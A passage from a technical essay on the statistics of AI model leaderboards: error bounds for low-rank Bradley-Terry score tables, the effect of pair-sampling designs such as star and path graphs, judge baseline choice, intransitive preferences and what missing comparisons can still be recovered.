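The argument so far uses squared errors in score gaps, but the estimator minimises the logistic loss. For a vote Y and a score gap η, this loss is log(1 + e^η) − Yη. Its second derivative is σ(η)σ(−η), the probability that one model wins multiplied by the probability it loses. This is also the Fisher information of one vote. It is largest, at 0.25, in an even match and falls quickly as one model becomes the clear favourite.

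If all scores lie between −B and B, no gap exceeds 2B, and the Fisher information is at least σ(2B)σ(−2B). The last column of the table gives the approximate number of votes needed to estimate that gap with a standard error of 0.5 from direct comparisons alone.

| Score bound B | Largest gap | Favourite's chance of winning | Fisher information per vote | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even match | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
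| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 226 |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

Even with 88,000 votes, the last row would include only about four upsets, which provide nearly all the information about the size of the gap. Lu and Negahban compare this problem to estimating a coin's chance of landing heads when that chance is extremely close to one.

A lopsided match can therefore provide as little information for an estimate as a rarely sampled one. When the scores differ by 10, a pair sampled at exactly the even rate contributes as much curvature as an evenly matched pair sampled at 0.00018 times that rate. Only the bound B on the scores limits this effect.

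The proof applies the lowest value, σ(2B)σ(−2B), to every vote, so the curvature of the loss is at least σ(2B)σ(−2B)/2 times the average squared error in the sampled gaps. This bound is pessimistic, because few pairs in a real table are as far apart as the best and worst scores allow.

### Noise and the upper bounds

Each vote contributes noise equal to its design matrix X multiplied by the difference between the vote's outcome and its predicted probability. At the true scores, these contributions have mean zero. The proof sets the nuclear-norm penalty λ to at least twice the largest singular value of their average.

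The size of that singular value depends on how the votes are distributed over rows and columns. For rows, the relevant matrix is E[XXᵀ], which is diagonal with entries 2ν_t. The upper bound on tasks keeps these at or below 2C_ν/d_t. For columns, it is E[XᵀX], and the upper bound on pairs keeps its largest eigenvalue at or below 2C_π/(d_m − 1). A standard inequality for sums of random matrices then shows that, with high probability, the largest singular value of the noise is at most of order

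√(C log(n d̄)/(n d_min)),

where C is the larger of C_ν and C_π, and d_min is the smaller of d_t and d_m. The lower bounds play no part in this step. A task with almost no votes adds almost no noise. Its problem is that it also adds almost no curvature.

### The average error

The fitted table has a total cost, loss plus penalty, no higher than that of the true table. Because λ is at least twice the noise, this comparison has two consequences. It forces Δ to be close to low rank, with a nuclear norm of at most 4√(2r)·‖Δ‖_F, so restricted strong convexity applies unless Δ is very spiky. And it limits the rise in loss to (3/2)·√(2r)·λ‖Δ‖_F. If κ denotes the curvature, then κ‖Δ‖_F² ≤ (3/2)·√(2r)·λ‖Δ‖_F, and dividing by κ‖Δ‖_F gives

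‖Δ‖_F ≤ 3√(2r)·λ/(2κ).

Li and colleagues substitute the noise level and the curvature to obtain a Frobenius error of order √(r d_t d_m d̄ log(n d̄)/n). The mean squared error per entry is therefore of order r d̄ log(n d̄)/n. Klopp's 2014 theorem gives the same rate for directly observed entries under a fixed sampling law, so observing gaps instead of entries does not change the rate.

They absorb the sampling constants into a general constant. Keeping them visible gives a mean squared error of order

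[C/(c_ν c_π)²] · [1/(σ(2B)σ(−2B))²] · r d̄ log(n d̄)/n.

Compared with uniform sampling, lower bounds of 1/2 and upper bounds of 2 multiply the error bound by 32. Reducing c_π alone from 1 to 0.1 multiplies it by 100. The dependence on c_π is squared because the penalty is unweighted, as in Klopp's bound. The scores have an even larger effect. Increasing B from 1 to 5 multiplies the bound by about five million, which makes it too large to be useful in practice.

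### Why ranking needs more than a small average error

In a 200 × 200 table, a root-mean-square error of 0.05 corresponds to a total squared error of 100, which is enough for all 200 scores of one model to be wrong by 0.7 while every other score is exact. The model's rank could then be wrong on every task. Chen and Li (2022), in *A Generalized Latent Factor Model Approach to Mixed-data Matrix Completion*, note that a vanishing average error implies only that the proportion of badly estimated entries goes to zero, which does not guarantee that any particular entry is accurate.

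Ranking models requires a bound on the entrywise error, the largest error anywhere in the table. Li and colleagues obtain it by building on the first stage, whose average error is small enough to locate the r hidden factors even if the estimates for some models are far off. Once the factors are known, each model has only r unknown strengths and each task only r unknown weights, and separate small regressions can estimate them.

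The procedure splits the votes at random into three equal parts.

1. The first part goes into the nuclear-norm fit. The leading r singular vectors of the result give provisional task weights, and an adjustment stops a few tasks from dominating them.
2. The second part updates the models one at a time. For each model, a logistic regression on all its votes estimates its r strengths, with the provisional task weights as predictors. The opponent's score from the first fit enters as a known offset.
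3. Subtracting the average strengths centres the model factors again. This leaves every difference between models unchanged.
4. The third part updates the tasks one at a time. For each task, a logistic regression estimates its r weights, with the differences between the two models' strengths as predictors.
5. Multiplying the updated weights and strengths gives the final table, which has rank r and centred rows.

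With 60,000 votes on the 200 × 200 table, each part contains 20,000. Each model then appears in about 200 votes in step 2, and each task in about 100 in step 4. If r = 3, each regression has three unknowns.

The offset in step 2 corrects for the strength of a model's opponents, so that a model that mostly met weak ones doesn't look better than it is. Splitting the votes keeps the noise in one part independent of the predictors and offsets computed from another. Chen and Li had used a similar row-then-column refinement for directly observed entries, both with and without splitting. Their error bound without splitting is larger by a factor of 1/√p, where p is the fraction of entries observed (a factor of 5 when p is 4%). They too assume that the smallest and largest sampling probabilities are of the same order.

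### Coverage of every model and task

In the refinement, each regression must succeed on its own, so an average over the table is no longer enough. For each regression, Li and colleagues prove that a solution exists near the truth if the noise and the errors carried over from earlier steps are small relative to that regression's curvature. They then show that this holds for all models and tasks simultaneously, a step that relies on coverage of every row and column.

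The lower bounds guarantee that a vote involves model u on task t with probability at least 2c_ν c_π/(d_t d_m). Model u therefore receives votes on all tasks, and the task weights that serve as predictors vary along all r factors. If people compare a model only on coding, all its votes share one set of task weights. Even thousands of votes then determine only the combination of its r strengths that matters for coding, and the individual strengths may remain undetermined.

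The upper bound on each pair's share has a separate purpose in this step, which is to keep u's comparisons from concentrating on one opponent. An opponent's score from the first fit may be badly wrong, since only the average error is controlled. These errors largely average out when u meets many opponents, but if u always meets the same opponent and that opponent's score is 0.7 too high, the estimate for u will also be about 0.7 too high.

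For a task, the lower bound on ν_t guarantees enough votes, and the lower bound on pairs guarantees enough variety among them. The pairwise identity returns here in matrix form. If ℓ_m is the vector of model m's strengths and L is the matrix with these vectors as its rows, then

Σ_{m<m'} (ℓ_m − ℓ_m')(ℓ_m − ℓ_m')ᵀ = d_m LᵀL.

The differences between models therefore cover every factor that the models cover, if no pair is much rarer than average. If a task had votes on only two pairs of models, it would have only two known gaps, too few to determine three weights.

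Each of these steps uses near-uniform sampling in a different way, and each would work under a weaker requirement.

| Part of the proof | Sampling bound used | Weaker requirement that would suffice there |
|---|---|---|
| Expected curvature of the first fit | lower, tasks and pairs | enough votes on each task, and comparisons that connect its models well |
| Noise in the first fit | upper, tasks and pairs | no task or model with far more than an average share of votes |
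| Curvature when updating a model | lower, tasks and pairs | votes on tasks that together involve all r factors |
| Errors carried over from opponents | upper, tasks and pairs | votes spread over many opponents and tasks |
| Curvature when updating a task | lower, tasks and pairs | enough votes, on pairs whose differences involve all r factors |

None of the weaker requirements gives every cell a positive probability. Near-uniform sampling is a simple way to satisfy them all without knowing the factors in advance.

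### The entrywise theorem

Theorem 3.1 of Li and colleagues combines these steps. It assumes near-uniform sampling, bounded scores, incoherence and a fixed rank r. It also requires that the scores do not shrink towards zero as the table grows, and that the weakest of the r factors is not negligible beside the strongest, since noise could otherwise hide a factor. If n is at least a constant times d̄ log^c(n d̄), then with probability at least 1 − n^(−a) every entry satisfies

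|Θ̂_tm − Θ_tm| ≤ ε_n, where ε_n is of order √(d̄ log^c(n d̄)/n).

The number a can be any fixed positive number, and the constants depend on a, r, B, the coherence, the relative strength of the factors and the sampling bounds. Apart from logarithms, the largest error in the table therefore shrinks at the same rate as the average error, roughly halving when the number of votes quadruples.

The theorem describes how the error scales, but it is not a guide to how many votes a platform should collect. The appendix sets the exponent c to at least 7, partly to support later results on confidence intervals. With every other constant set to 1, the condition on n would then require more than ten trillion votes for a 200 × 200 table.

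*Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) gives a similar guarantee using a different method. It studies users who compare items, with one row of scores per user. The method estimates a table of winning probabilities with a column for every pair of items, converts the probabilities into score gaps, and averages the gaps to recover the scores. Its entrywise bound has a similar rate when there are about as many users as pairs, but is weaker when pairs far outnumber users, as in a 200 × 200 score table. The sampling condition is also stricter within a row, since all pairs must be equally likely to be sampled for a given user. Only the overall sampling rate may vary between users, and only within a constant factor.

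### From entrywise error to the top K

If no estimated score is wrong by more than ε, any two models whose true scores differ by more than 2ε are ranked in the right order. Li and colleagues apply this to the K best models on a task. The estimated top K is correct if the true scores of the models in places K and K + 1 differ by more than 2ε. If the difference is smaller, mistakes can involve only models whose true scores lie within 2ε of the midpoint between those two scores.

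Whether a given entrywise error bound guarantees the correct top two models on a task depends only on that task's gap between second and third place. In the invented table, this gap is 2.0 in mathematics, 1.0 in coding and creative writing, and 0.5 in instruction following. An entrywise error of at most 0.3 guarantees the correct top two on the first three tasks but not on instruction following, where errors of that size could swap models A and C.

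### The simulation

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial tables with 50 tasks, 50 models and rank 5. They drew the factors from a normal distribution and scaled the scores to lie between −5 and 5. They generated between 4,000 and 32,000 votes and compared their estimates with separate Bradley-Terry fits for each task. The results below give the fraction of top-K places that each method filled with the wrong model, averaged over the 50 tasks and 200 trials resampled from their completed runs. Choosing at random would give 0.90 for the top 5 and 0.80 for the top 10.

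| Votes | Votes per task | Top 5, low rank | Top 5, separate fits | Top 10, low rank | Top 10, separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 80 | 0.482 | 0.730 | 0.388 | 0.596 |
| 8,000 | 160 | 0.339 | 0.617 | 0.257 | 0.489 |
| 16,000 | 320 | 0.237 | 0.479 | 0.181 | 0.366 |
| 32,000 | 640 | 0.167 | 0.360 | 0.129 | 0.269 |

The low-rank method was more accurate with 8,000 votes than the separate fits were with 32,000, but at 8,000 votes it still got about a third of the top-5 places wrong. Its Frobenius and entrywise errors fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem predicts.

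With 4,000 votes, the separate fits had a Frobenius error above 1,000, or a root-mean-square error of more than 20 points per score. This is probably because each model appeared in only about three votes per task. Many models would have won or lost all of their votes on a task, in which case the likelihood keeps rising as their estimated scores move towards infinity. Part of the advantage in Frobenius error may therefore come from the limit on score size and the penalty, which the separate fits may have lacked. The top-K comparison is less sensitive to this because it depends only on the order of the scores.

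The score range also shows how pessimistic the theorem's constants are. With B = 5, the lowest possible Fisher information is 0.000045, and the theoretical bound is useless at these sample sizes. The estimates were still informative because most pairs in such a table have scores much closer than the maximum gap of 10.

In the simulation, Li and colleagues drew tasks and pairs uniformly, so every relative sampling probability was exactly 1 and the sampling condition was not tested. The results support using low rank when votes are scarce but evenly spread. They do not show how quickly accuracy declines when some tasks or pairs become rare.

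## Which pairs must be compared within a single task

Near-uniform sampling requires votes on every pair of models, but the curvature argument only requires comparisons that connect a task's models well. This is easiest to see for a single task with d models, n votes and pair probabilities π({m, m'}). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so votes on those two pairs also determine the gap between A and C.

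### The comparison graph and its spectral gap

The comparison graph has a node for each model and an edge for each pair that the sampling law can draw, weighted by the pair's probability. Its Laplacian is the d × d matrix

L = Σ_{m<m'} π({m, m'}) (e_m − e_m')(e_m − e_m')ᵀ.

Each diagonal entry is the share of votes that involve one model, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the probability of one pair. If z contains the errors in the estimated scores, the expected squared error in the gap that a random vote samples is

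zᵀLz = Σ_{m<m'} π({m, m'}) (z_m − z_m')².

Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change any difference between scores, so L always has an eigenvalue of zero. The next smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is the spectral gap. Every centred z satisfies zᵀLz ≥ λ₂‖z‖², with equality for the pattern of errors that is hardest to detect from the votes. The spectral gap is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected.

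A lower bound on every pair's probability implies a lower bound on the spectral gap. For a single task, the curvature inequality becomes zᵀLz ≥ [2c_π/(d − 1)] ‖z‖², so λ₂ ≥ 2c_π/(d − 1). The curvature step in the proof by Li and colleagues requires only this bound on λ₂. If every task's graph has a spectral gap of at least 2c/(d_m − 1), their curvature bound holds with c in place of c_π, even if many pairs have probability zero.

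No design can have a spectral gap above 2/(d − 1). The eigenvalues of L add up to 2, as Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) note in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. One eigenvalue is zero, so the other d − 1 average 2/(d − 1). Only uniform sampling of all pairs makes those d − 1 eigenvalues equal and reaches this maximum.

### All pairs, a star and a path

Suppose a task has 30 models and a budget of 11,600 votes. One design spreads the votes evenly over all 435 pairs. In a star design, every vote compares one baseline model with one of the others. In a path design, the models are arranged in a line and voters compare only neighbours. The star and the path each use 29 pairs, with 400 votes per pair.

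To isolate the effect of the design, assume that the models are close enough in strength for every vote to carry the same Fisher information I. In large samples, the variance of an estimated score difference is then

(e_m − e_m')ᵀ L⁺ (e_m − e_m') / (nI),

where L⁺ is the inverse of L on centred vectors. The table leaves out the common factor 1/I in the variances and uses I = 0.25, the value for an even match, in the standard errors.

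| Design | Pairs compared | Spectral gap | Score difference | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 435 | 2/29 ≈ 0.069 | any two models | (d − 1)/n | 0.10 |
| Star | 29 | 1/29 ≈ 0.034 | two non-baseline models | 2(d − 1)/n | 0.14 |
| Path | 29 | 0.00038 | the two ends | (d − 1)²/n | 0.54 |

The star never compares 406 of the 435 pairs, yet the variance of the estimated difference between two non-baseline models is only twice what it would be if the votes covered all pairs. That difference is the sum of two gaps, each measured with 400 votes. The star's spectral gap is half the maximum, which is the minimum that near-uniform sampling with c_π = 1/2 guarantees.

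Even when voters compare all pairs, most of the information about each pair's score difference is indirect. Each pair receives about 27 votes, which on their own would give its score difference a variance of 435/n. The two models can also be compared indirectly through each of the other 28, and combining all the votes reduces the variance to 29/n. Direct comparisons therefore provide a fifteenth of the information. If one pair lost its votes and the rest kept theirs, the variance for that pair would rise to about 31/n.

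The path uses as many pairs as the star but has a far smaller spectral gap. The estimated difference between its end models is a sum of 29 measured differences, each with its own error. *Ranking and synchronization from pairwise measurements via SVD* by d'Aspremont, Cucuringu and Tyagi (2020) describes the same accumulation of errors when adding noisy differences along a chain. The path measures differences between neighbours as precisely as the star measures differences from its baseline, so a path can identify small local differences while leaving the overall order uncertain.

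The star violates both the lower and upper bounds of near-uniform sampling. Most of its pairs have probability zero, and the rest have 15 times their probability under uniform sampling, a ratio that grows as d/2. For a single task, the only penalty for this concentration is the factor of two. It matters more for the score table, because the upper bounds limit the noise in the nuclear-norm fit. If every task used the same baseline, the largest eigenvalue in the noise bound for the columns would be 15 times its value under uniform sampling.

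### The choice of baseline

Benchmarks that use a language model as the judge, such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, often adopt a star design to save money. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) examined this practice in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They had judges compare all pairs of 22 models on 750 prompts, then checked how well each model would have served as the baseline (which they call the anchor).

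With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. The ranking it produced had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the all-pairs ranking, or about 5 of the 231 pairs in the wrong order. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest model in the set, with a correlation of 0.818, or about 21 pairs in the wrong order. o3 beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. Very weak baselines also did badly.

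This is the Fisher information effect from the error bound. If the baseline leads every other model by 4 points, each vote's Fisher information is 0.018 instead of 0.25, and the star's variances are 14 times as large. When votes differ in information, the Laplacian should weight each pair by its sampling probability times its Fisher information, because a graph that is well connected by vote counts can be poorly connected under this weighting.

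The experiment does not directly test the factor of two. The all-pairs ranking used eleven times as many judgments as each star, so part of the disagreement between them reflects the star's smaller sample. Comparing the baselines with each other is more informative because every star had the same number of judgments.

### Error bounds for a general graph

Shah and colleagues extend this analysis from three designs to any connected graph. They cover a family of models that includes Bradley-Terry, assume that scores lie between −B and B, and fit them by maximum likelihood within that range. With B fixed, the expected total squared error over the d scores is at most of order

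d/(λ₂n).

They also prove that no method or choice of pairs can achieve an error below order d²/n for every set of scores. A design whose spectral gap is at least a fixed multiple of 1/d therefore has the best possible rate. All pairs and the star qualify, as does a constant-degree expander, a sparse graph in which every model has only a few opponents but no large group is weakly linked to the rest. For Arena's 427 models, a graph with four opponents per model has 854 edges, less than 1% of the 90,951 pairs. Not every sparse graph qualifies. A path gives each model at most two opponents, but its spectral gap is too small.

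For the path, the spectral gap shrinks as 1/d³, and the upper bound is of order d⁴/n. Shah and colleagues' lower bound is of order d³/n, smaller by a factor of d. The upper bound is pessimistic because it treats errors in every direction as if they were as hard to detect as errors in the worst direction. With 30 models, a path looks about 180 times worse than all pairs by the ratio of spectral gaps, but only about 10 times worse by the large-sample variance averaged over all pairs of models.

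Shah and colleagues conjecture that the best achievable error is proportional to the sum of the reciprocals of the nonzero eigenvalues, divided by n. The large-sample variances have this form, which gives d³/n for the path. Lee and Courtade proved the lower bound in this conjecture in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*.

The design has almost no effect on the weighted error zᵀLz, which Shah and colleagues prove is of order d/n for every connected graph. Scores from a path with 11,600 votes predict the next vote between neighbours about as well as scores from the all-pairs design predict the next vote on a random pair. The designs differ when someone uses the path's scores to compare models far apart on it. The same distinction between weighted and unweighted error arises in matrix completion.

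The published version of the paper, by Shah and colleagues (2016), includes a test with human judgments. They asked workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to compare the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities. They randomly divided the 140 workers in each experiment among five designs. The all-pairs design gave the smallest errors overall and the path the largest, as the theory predicts. Shah and colleagues warn that real judgments may not follow the assumed model, and leave open how this affects the choice of design.

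### Two groups that rarely meet

Split the 30 models into two groups of 15, and let ε be the total probability that a vote compares models from different groups. Consider an error that makes every score in one group too high by 1 and every score in the other too low by 1. Only votes across the groups can reveal it. For this z, each such vote contributes a squared gap of 4, so zᵀLz = 4ε, while ‖z‖² = d. Therefore

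λ₂ ≤ 4ε/d.

With ε = 0.01, the spectral gap is at most 0.0013, about a fiftieth of the maximum. About 116 of the 11,600 votes cross between the groups. If the votes are otherwise evenly spread within and across the groups, the offset between the two group averages has a standard error of 0.19. Under uniform sampling, about 6,000 votes would cross, and the standard error would be 0.03.

Rankings within each group are slightly more precise than under uniform sampling. The variance of a score difference between two models in the same group is about 28/n, compared with 29/n under uniform sampling, because more of the votes compare models within a group. Of the 29 nonzero eigenvalues, 28 are close to 0.071 and only one is small.

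At ε = 0, that last eigenvalue becomes zero and the votes cannot determine the offset, however many there are. As d'Aspremont and colleagues point out, even exact differences could not determine it. This is easy to miss because software may still produce a complete ranking. For instance, a small penalty on squared scores makes each group's average zero, so the leaderboard would treat the two groups as equally strong on average without any evidence from the votes.

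The number of missing pairs does not reliably indicate this danger. The star leaves 406 pairs uncompared, yet every score difference is still a sum of measured gaps. The two separate groups leave only 225 pairs uncompared, but because the offset between the groups is unobserved, so is the difference between any two models from different groups. A lower bound on the probability of comparing each pair prevents this. So does a lower bound on the total probability of comparisons between the two sides of every possible split of the models, if that bound is large enough to keep the spectral gap at order 1/d.

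### When the estimate is finite

A connected comparison graph is enough to determine the models' scores when each compared pair has unlimited votes. With a finite sample, the outcomes matter too, because a model that wins all of its votes has no finite best-fitting score.

A unique, finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists if and only if, for every way of dividing the models into two non-empty groups, some model in each group has beaten some model in the other at least once. Han, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic Theory of Sparse Bradley–Terry Model*, attribute this condition to Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957.

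Ford's condition is much harder to meet in a star because every non-baseline model must have at least one win and one loss against the baseline. Suppose that the baseline leads 29 equal models by 4 points and faces each of them in 100 votes. Each vote has a 1.8% chance of an upset, so about five of the 29 models will never win, and the votes cannot be used to rank those five among themselves. The chance that all 29 models win at least once is below 1%. If the same 2,900 votes covered all pairs evenly, the equal models would beat one another often, so a single upset against the strongest model would usually be enough to satisfy the condition, and the chance of seeing no upset is only about 3%. Shah and colleagues always get finite scores because they impose the limit B, but in such cases the limit, rather than the votes, determines how extreme the scores are.

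Han and colleagues study how few pairs need to be compared when each pair among n models is compared at random with probability p_n. They prove that all scores converge together if p_n is at least (log n)³/n and the true scores stay within a fixed range. The fraction of pairs compared can therefore go to zero as n grows. For Arena's 427 models, however, (log n)³/n is about 52%, against 1.4% for the connectivity level (log n)/n, so the result is more relevant to very large collections than to current leaderboards. The later theorem by Han, Luo and Xu reduces the extra logarithmic factor.

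The connectivity level contains a logarithm because the pairs are drawn at random. With 427 models, random pairing needs about 1,300 pairs before every model is likely to be connected, for the same coupon-collector reason that applies to row coverage. A platform that chooses its pairs can connect all the models with 426 pairs.

In simulations, Han and colleagues found that Ford's condition often failed at low sampling rates, especially when the models differed widely in strength.

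| Models | Average comparisons per model | Failures, equal models | Failures, largest odds √n to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 70% | 96% |
| 200 | 14 | 26% | 87% |
| 500 | 23 | 1% | 56% |
| 100 | 21 | 0.3% | 7% |

At odds of √n to 1, the best of 100 models beats the worst 91% of the time, so the final column does not require extreme differences between models. Roughly doubling the comparisons per model reduced the failure rate from 96% to 7%.

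### If preferences are not transitive

All these savings rely on adding score gaps, which is valid only if one score per model explains the votes. Suppose a task mixes three equally common kinds of prompt. Voters almost always rank the models A, B, C on one kind, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on the third. Over the whole task, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about two times in three.

A star with B as the baseline would show A beating B 67% of the time and B beating C 67% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies the odds, 2 to 1 in each case, and predicts that A beats C 80% of the time. The true figure is 33%. More comparisons with B would only make the wrong prediction more precise. Comparing all three pairs would give A, B and C equal scores, which also miss the cycle, but the data would show that the Bradley-Terry model does not fit.

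A star cannot provide such a warning. It has 29 win rates and 29 free scores, so the Bradley-Terry model can exactly fit any set of win rates that are neither 0% nor 100%. Comparing all pairs gives 435 win rates, 406 more than are needed to estimate the same 29 scores, and these extra win rates test whether the model fits.

Violations occur when language models act as judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis et al., 2025) compared 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the overall win rates contained no cycles, but the sizes of the gaps did not always add up. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should have done the same, but it won 72% of the time. When each of the 20 models in turn served as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Some of these changes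 may come from sampling error between closely matched models. The judges are also old, and the weaker one, GPT-3.5-Turbo, was much less consistent on individual prompts. The study supports checking for intransitivity, but it does not show how common it is among human voters or current judges.

Even a clear ranking of the models may not be enough to infer missing pairs. Strong stochastic transitivity assumes only that a better model is at least as likely as a worse one to beat any given opponent, and it puts no numerical scale on the differences. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows that some tables of win probabilities satisfy this assumption but are far from every statistical model that gives each competitor a single score. If every pair is compared, the win probabilities can still be estimated at nearly the same rate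 as under those score-based models. If the transitivity assumption is weakened much further, estimation becomes almost as hard as with no structure.

Under strong stochastic transitivity, the star loses its advantage. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) proves that even unlimited votes on the edges of a star or a path can leave most of the table of win probabilities undetermined. Suppose the better of any two models wins 60% of the time, however large the difference between them. Comparisons with the baseline then show which models are better than it and which are worse, but not the order within either group.

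Pananjady and colleagues also find a case where two separate groups do better than a star. If models are assigned to the groups at random, each group is a fair sample of all the models, so a model's win rate within its group indicates its overall rank. This would not work without random assignment, for example if one group contained older models and the other their successors.

Once cycles are possible, a minimum sampling rate for every pair matters again. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, replace the single score with an approximately low-rank table of pairwise advantages. Their best-fitting model for the video game StarCraft II implied that more than 70% of player triplets violated stochastic transitivity. Their main theorem assumes that all pairs have comparison rates of the same order, with a minimum of order (log n)/n. They can drop the requirement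 of similar rates if they accept a different error bound, but the theorem still requires a minimum rate for every pair, not just a connected graph.

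## What low rank recovers when comparisons are missing

If no vote on a task compares a model in one group with a model in another, that task's votes cannot determine which group is better. Under low rank, votes on other tasks often can, because all tasks share the same r factors. Some cells can therefore have zero sampling probability, which near-uniform sampling does not allow, and their score gaps can still be estimated.

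### A task as a small regression

Suppose that votes on other tasks have already determined every model's r strengths, collected in a vector ℓ_m. A new task t then has only r unknowns, its weights w_t, and each of its score gaps equals w_tᵀ(ℓ_m − ℓ_m'). Estimating the weights is a logistic regression with the differences in strength as predictors, as in the final step of the refinement by Li and colleagues. The votes determine the weights well if the r × r matrix

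S_t = Σ_{m<m'} π_t({m, m'}) (ℓ_m − ℓ_m')(ℓ_m − ℓ_m')ᵀ

is well conditioned, meaning that its smallest eigenvalue is not far below its largest. The smallest eigenvalue and the Fisher information of the votes together set the curvature of this regression, and the refinement needs the lower bound on pair probabilities here only to keep that eigenvalue away from zero.

Any r pairs with linearly independent differences give S_t full rank. With three factors and 200 models, three of the 19,900 pairs can be enough, and they do not have to connect the models. In the invented table with four tasks and four models, take the coding and creative-writing rows as the two factors. The strengths are then (1.0, −0.5) for A, (0.5, 1.0) for B, (−0.5, 0.5) for C and (−1.0, −1.0) for D. Suppose that voters on instruction following compare only A with B and C with D. Their votes show that A trails B by 1.0 and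 that C leads D by 2.0, so the two weights satisfy

0.5w₁ − 1.5w₂ = −1.0 and 0.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ = 2.0.

The solution is w₁ = w₂ = 1, which correctly puts A ahead of C by 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5. The instruction-following data alone could not determine this gap, because its comparison graph is disconnected and has a spectral gap of zero. Knowing the strengths helps because only the two weights can then be wrong, and any error in them would change at least one of the two measured gaps.

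### A rank-one example

Indirect estimates are usually less precise. Suppose there is one factor, four models have strengths 3, 1, −1 and −3, and a task has weight 0.5. The true scores are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If 100 voters compare the first two models and nobody compares any others, the estimated gap between those two is 1, with a standard error of about 0.23. The first and fourth models differ by three times as much in strength, so the predicted gap and its standard error are also three times as large, at 3 and about 0.68.

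The choice of pair matters, as the table shows for three ways of spending the 100 votes.

| Pair compared | Difference in strength | True gap | Standard error of that gap | Standard error of the gap between first and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 2 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| First and third | 4 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| First and fourth | 6 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Comparing the first model with the third is very slightly better than comparing the first with the fourth, because the match is less lopsided. Votes between two equally strong models have the highest Fisher information per vote, but they can't be used to estimate the task's weight. If the strengths were 3 and 2.8, the prediction would be 30 times the measured gap, with a standard error of about 6.

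These figures depend on knowing the strengths exactly. If the fourth model's strength were really −2.5, the true gap would be 2.75, and no number of votes between the first two models would correct the prediction of 3.

### Missing pairs, missing tasks and missing models

A low-rank assumption makes it possible to estimate a missing comparison between two models because both appear in other comparisons, but it cannot recover results for a task with no votes or a model with no comparisons.

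| Never observed | Recoverable under low rank? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of models, on one task or on all | yes | other votes that determine both models' strengths and the task's weights |
| One model, on one task | yes | votes on that model in other tasks whose weights cover all r factors |
| Every pair between two groups, on one task | yes | known strengths for both groups, and within-group differences that cover all r factors |
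| Every pair between two groups, on every task | no | cross-group votes on some tasks |
| A whole task | no | votes on the task, or outside information |
| A whole model | no | votes on the model, or outside information |

*Optimal Transfer Learning for Missing Not-at-Random Matrix Completion* (Jalan, Jedra and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the negative results for directly observed entries. Its examples come from biology, where a failed patient sample or gene probe removes an entire row or column. The mean squared error then cannot shrink to zero for every table, even among incoherent, low-rank tables.

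Jalan and colleagues compensate for the missing entries with a second table that has the same row and column factors, combined in a different way. Once those factors are known, the target table has only r² unknowns, where r is the number of factors, so a score table with three factors would have nine. One could perhaps use a complete table from an automated judge to fill in a table of human votes, if the two shared their factors. Their error bound has one term that falls as observations of the target accumulate and another that comes from errors in the factors taken from the second table. More target data does not reduce the second term, just as more votes could not correct the wrong strength in the rank-one example.

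The models' strengths must also be estimated from the votes, and counting unknowns gives the minimum number of gaps the votes must measure. In a centred table with 200 tasks, 200 models and three factors, 600 of the 1,188 free parameters are task weights and 588 describe the models. A task's first three independent gaps (gaps that are not sums or differences of one another) determine only its own weights. Any further gaps give information about the models. The votes must therefore measure an average of at least 3 + 588/200, or nearly six, independent gaps per task, out of a possible 199.

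If every task had votes on only three pairs, even an unlimited number of tasks would not help, because almost any set of model strengths could reproduce the measured gaps with suitable weights. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) prove a similar result in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* for users who prefer whichever item lies closer to their personal ideal. The users share an unknown way of measuring distance between items described by d features. If the number of comparisons per user is small relative to d, even infinitely many users generally reveal nothing about the shared distance, except when the items themselves have low-dimensional structure.

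For the same kind of model, *One for All* (2022) derives a count similar to the one above, in which each user needs d measurements for their own ideal point plus a share of the measurements needed for the common distance. It also gives a counterexample in which the number of measurements meets this count but the solution is still not unique, because some measurements repeat the same information.

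### Two groups that never meet on any task

Suppose the models form two groups and voters never compare models from different groups on any task, as would happen if a platform retired all its old models on the day it added their successors. Without assuming low rank, each task has its own unknown offset between the groups' average scores, so a table with 200 tasks has 200 unknown offsets.

Let g be the difference between the average strengths of the first group and those of the second, a vector of length r. The offset on task t is

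o_t = w_tᵀg.

Votes within the groups determine every gap between models in the same group. If these models differ along all r factors, the gaps also determine the task weights, up to a change of coordinates that does not affect the argument. Only g is then unknown, and the data cannot determine it because every choice of g gives a table of rank at most r that fits all the votes. Low rank still reduces the number of unknowns from one per task to r in total.

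Each task with enough cross-group votes determines one offset, which gives one linear equation for g. With r such tasks whose weights are linearly independent, we can solve for g. The table illustrates this with invented data, where A and B are in one group and C and D are in the other.

| Task | A minus B | C minus D | Offset between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
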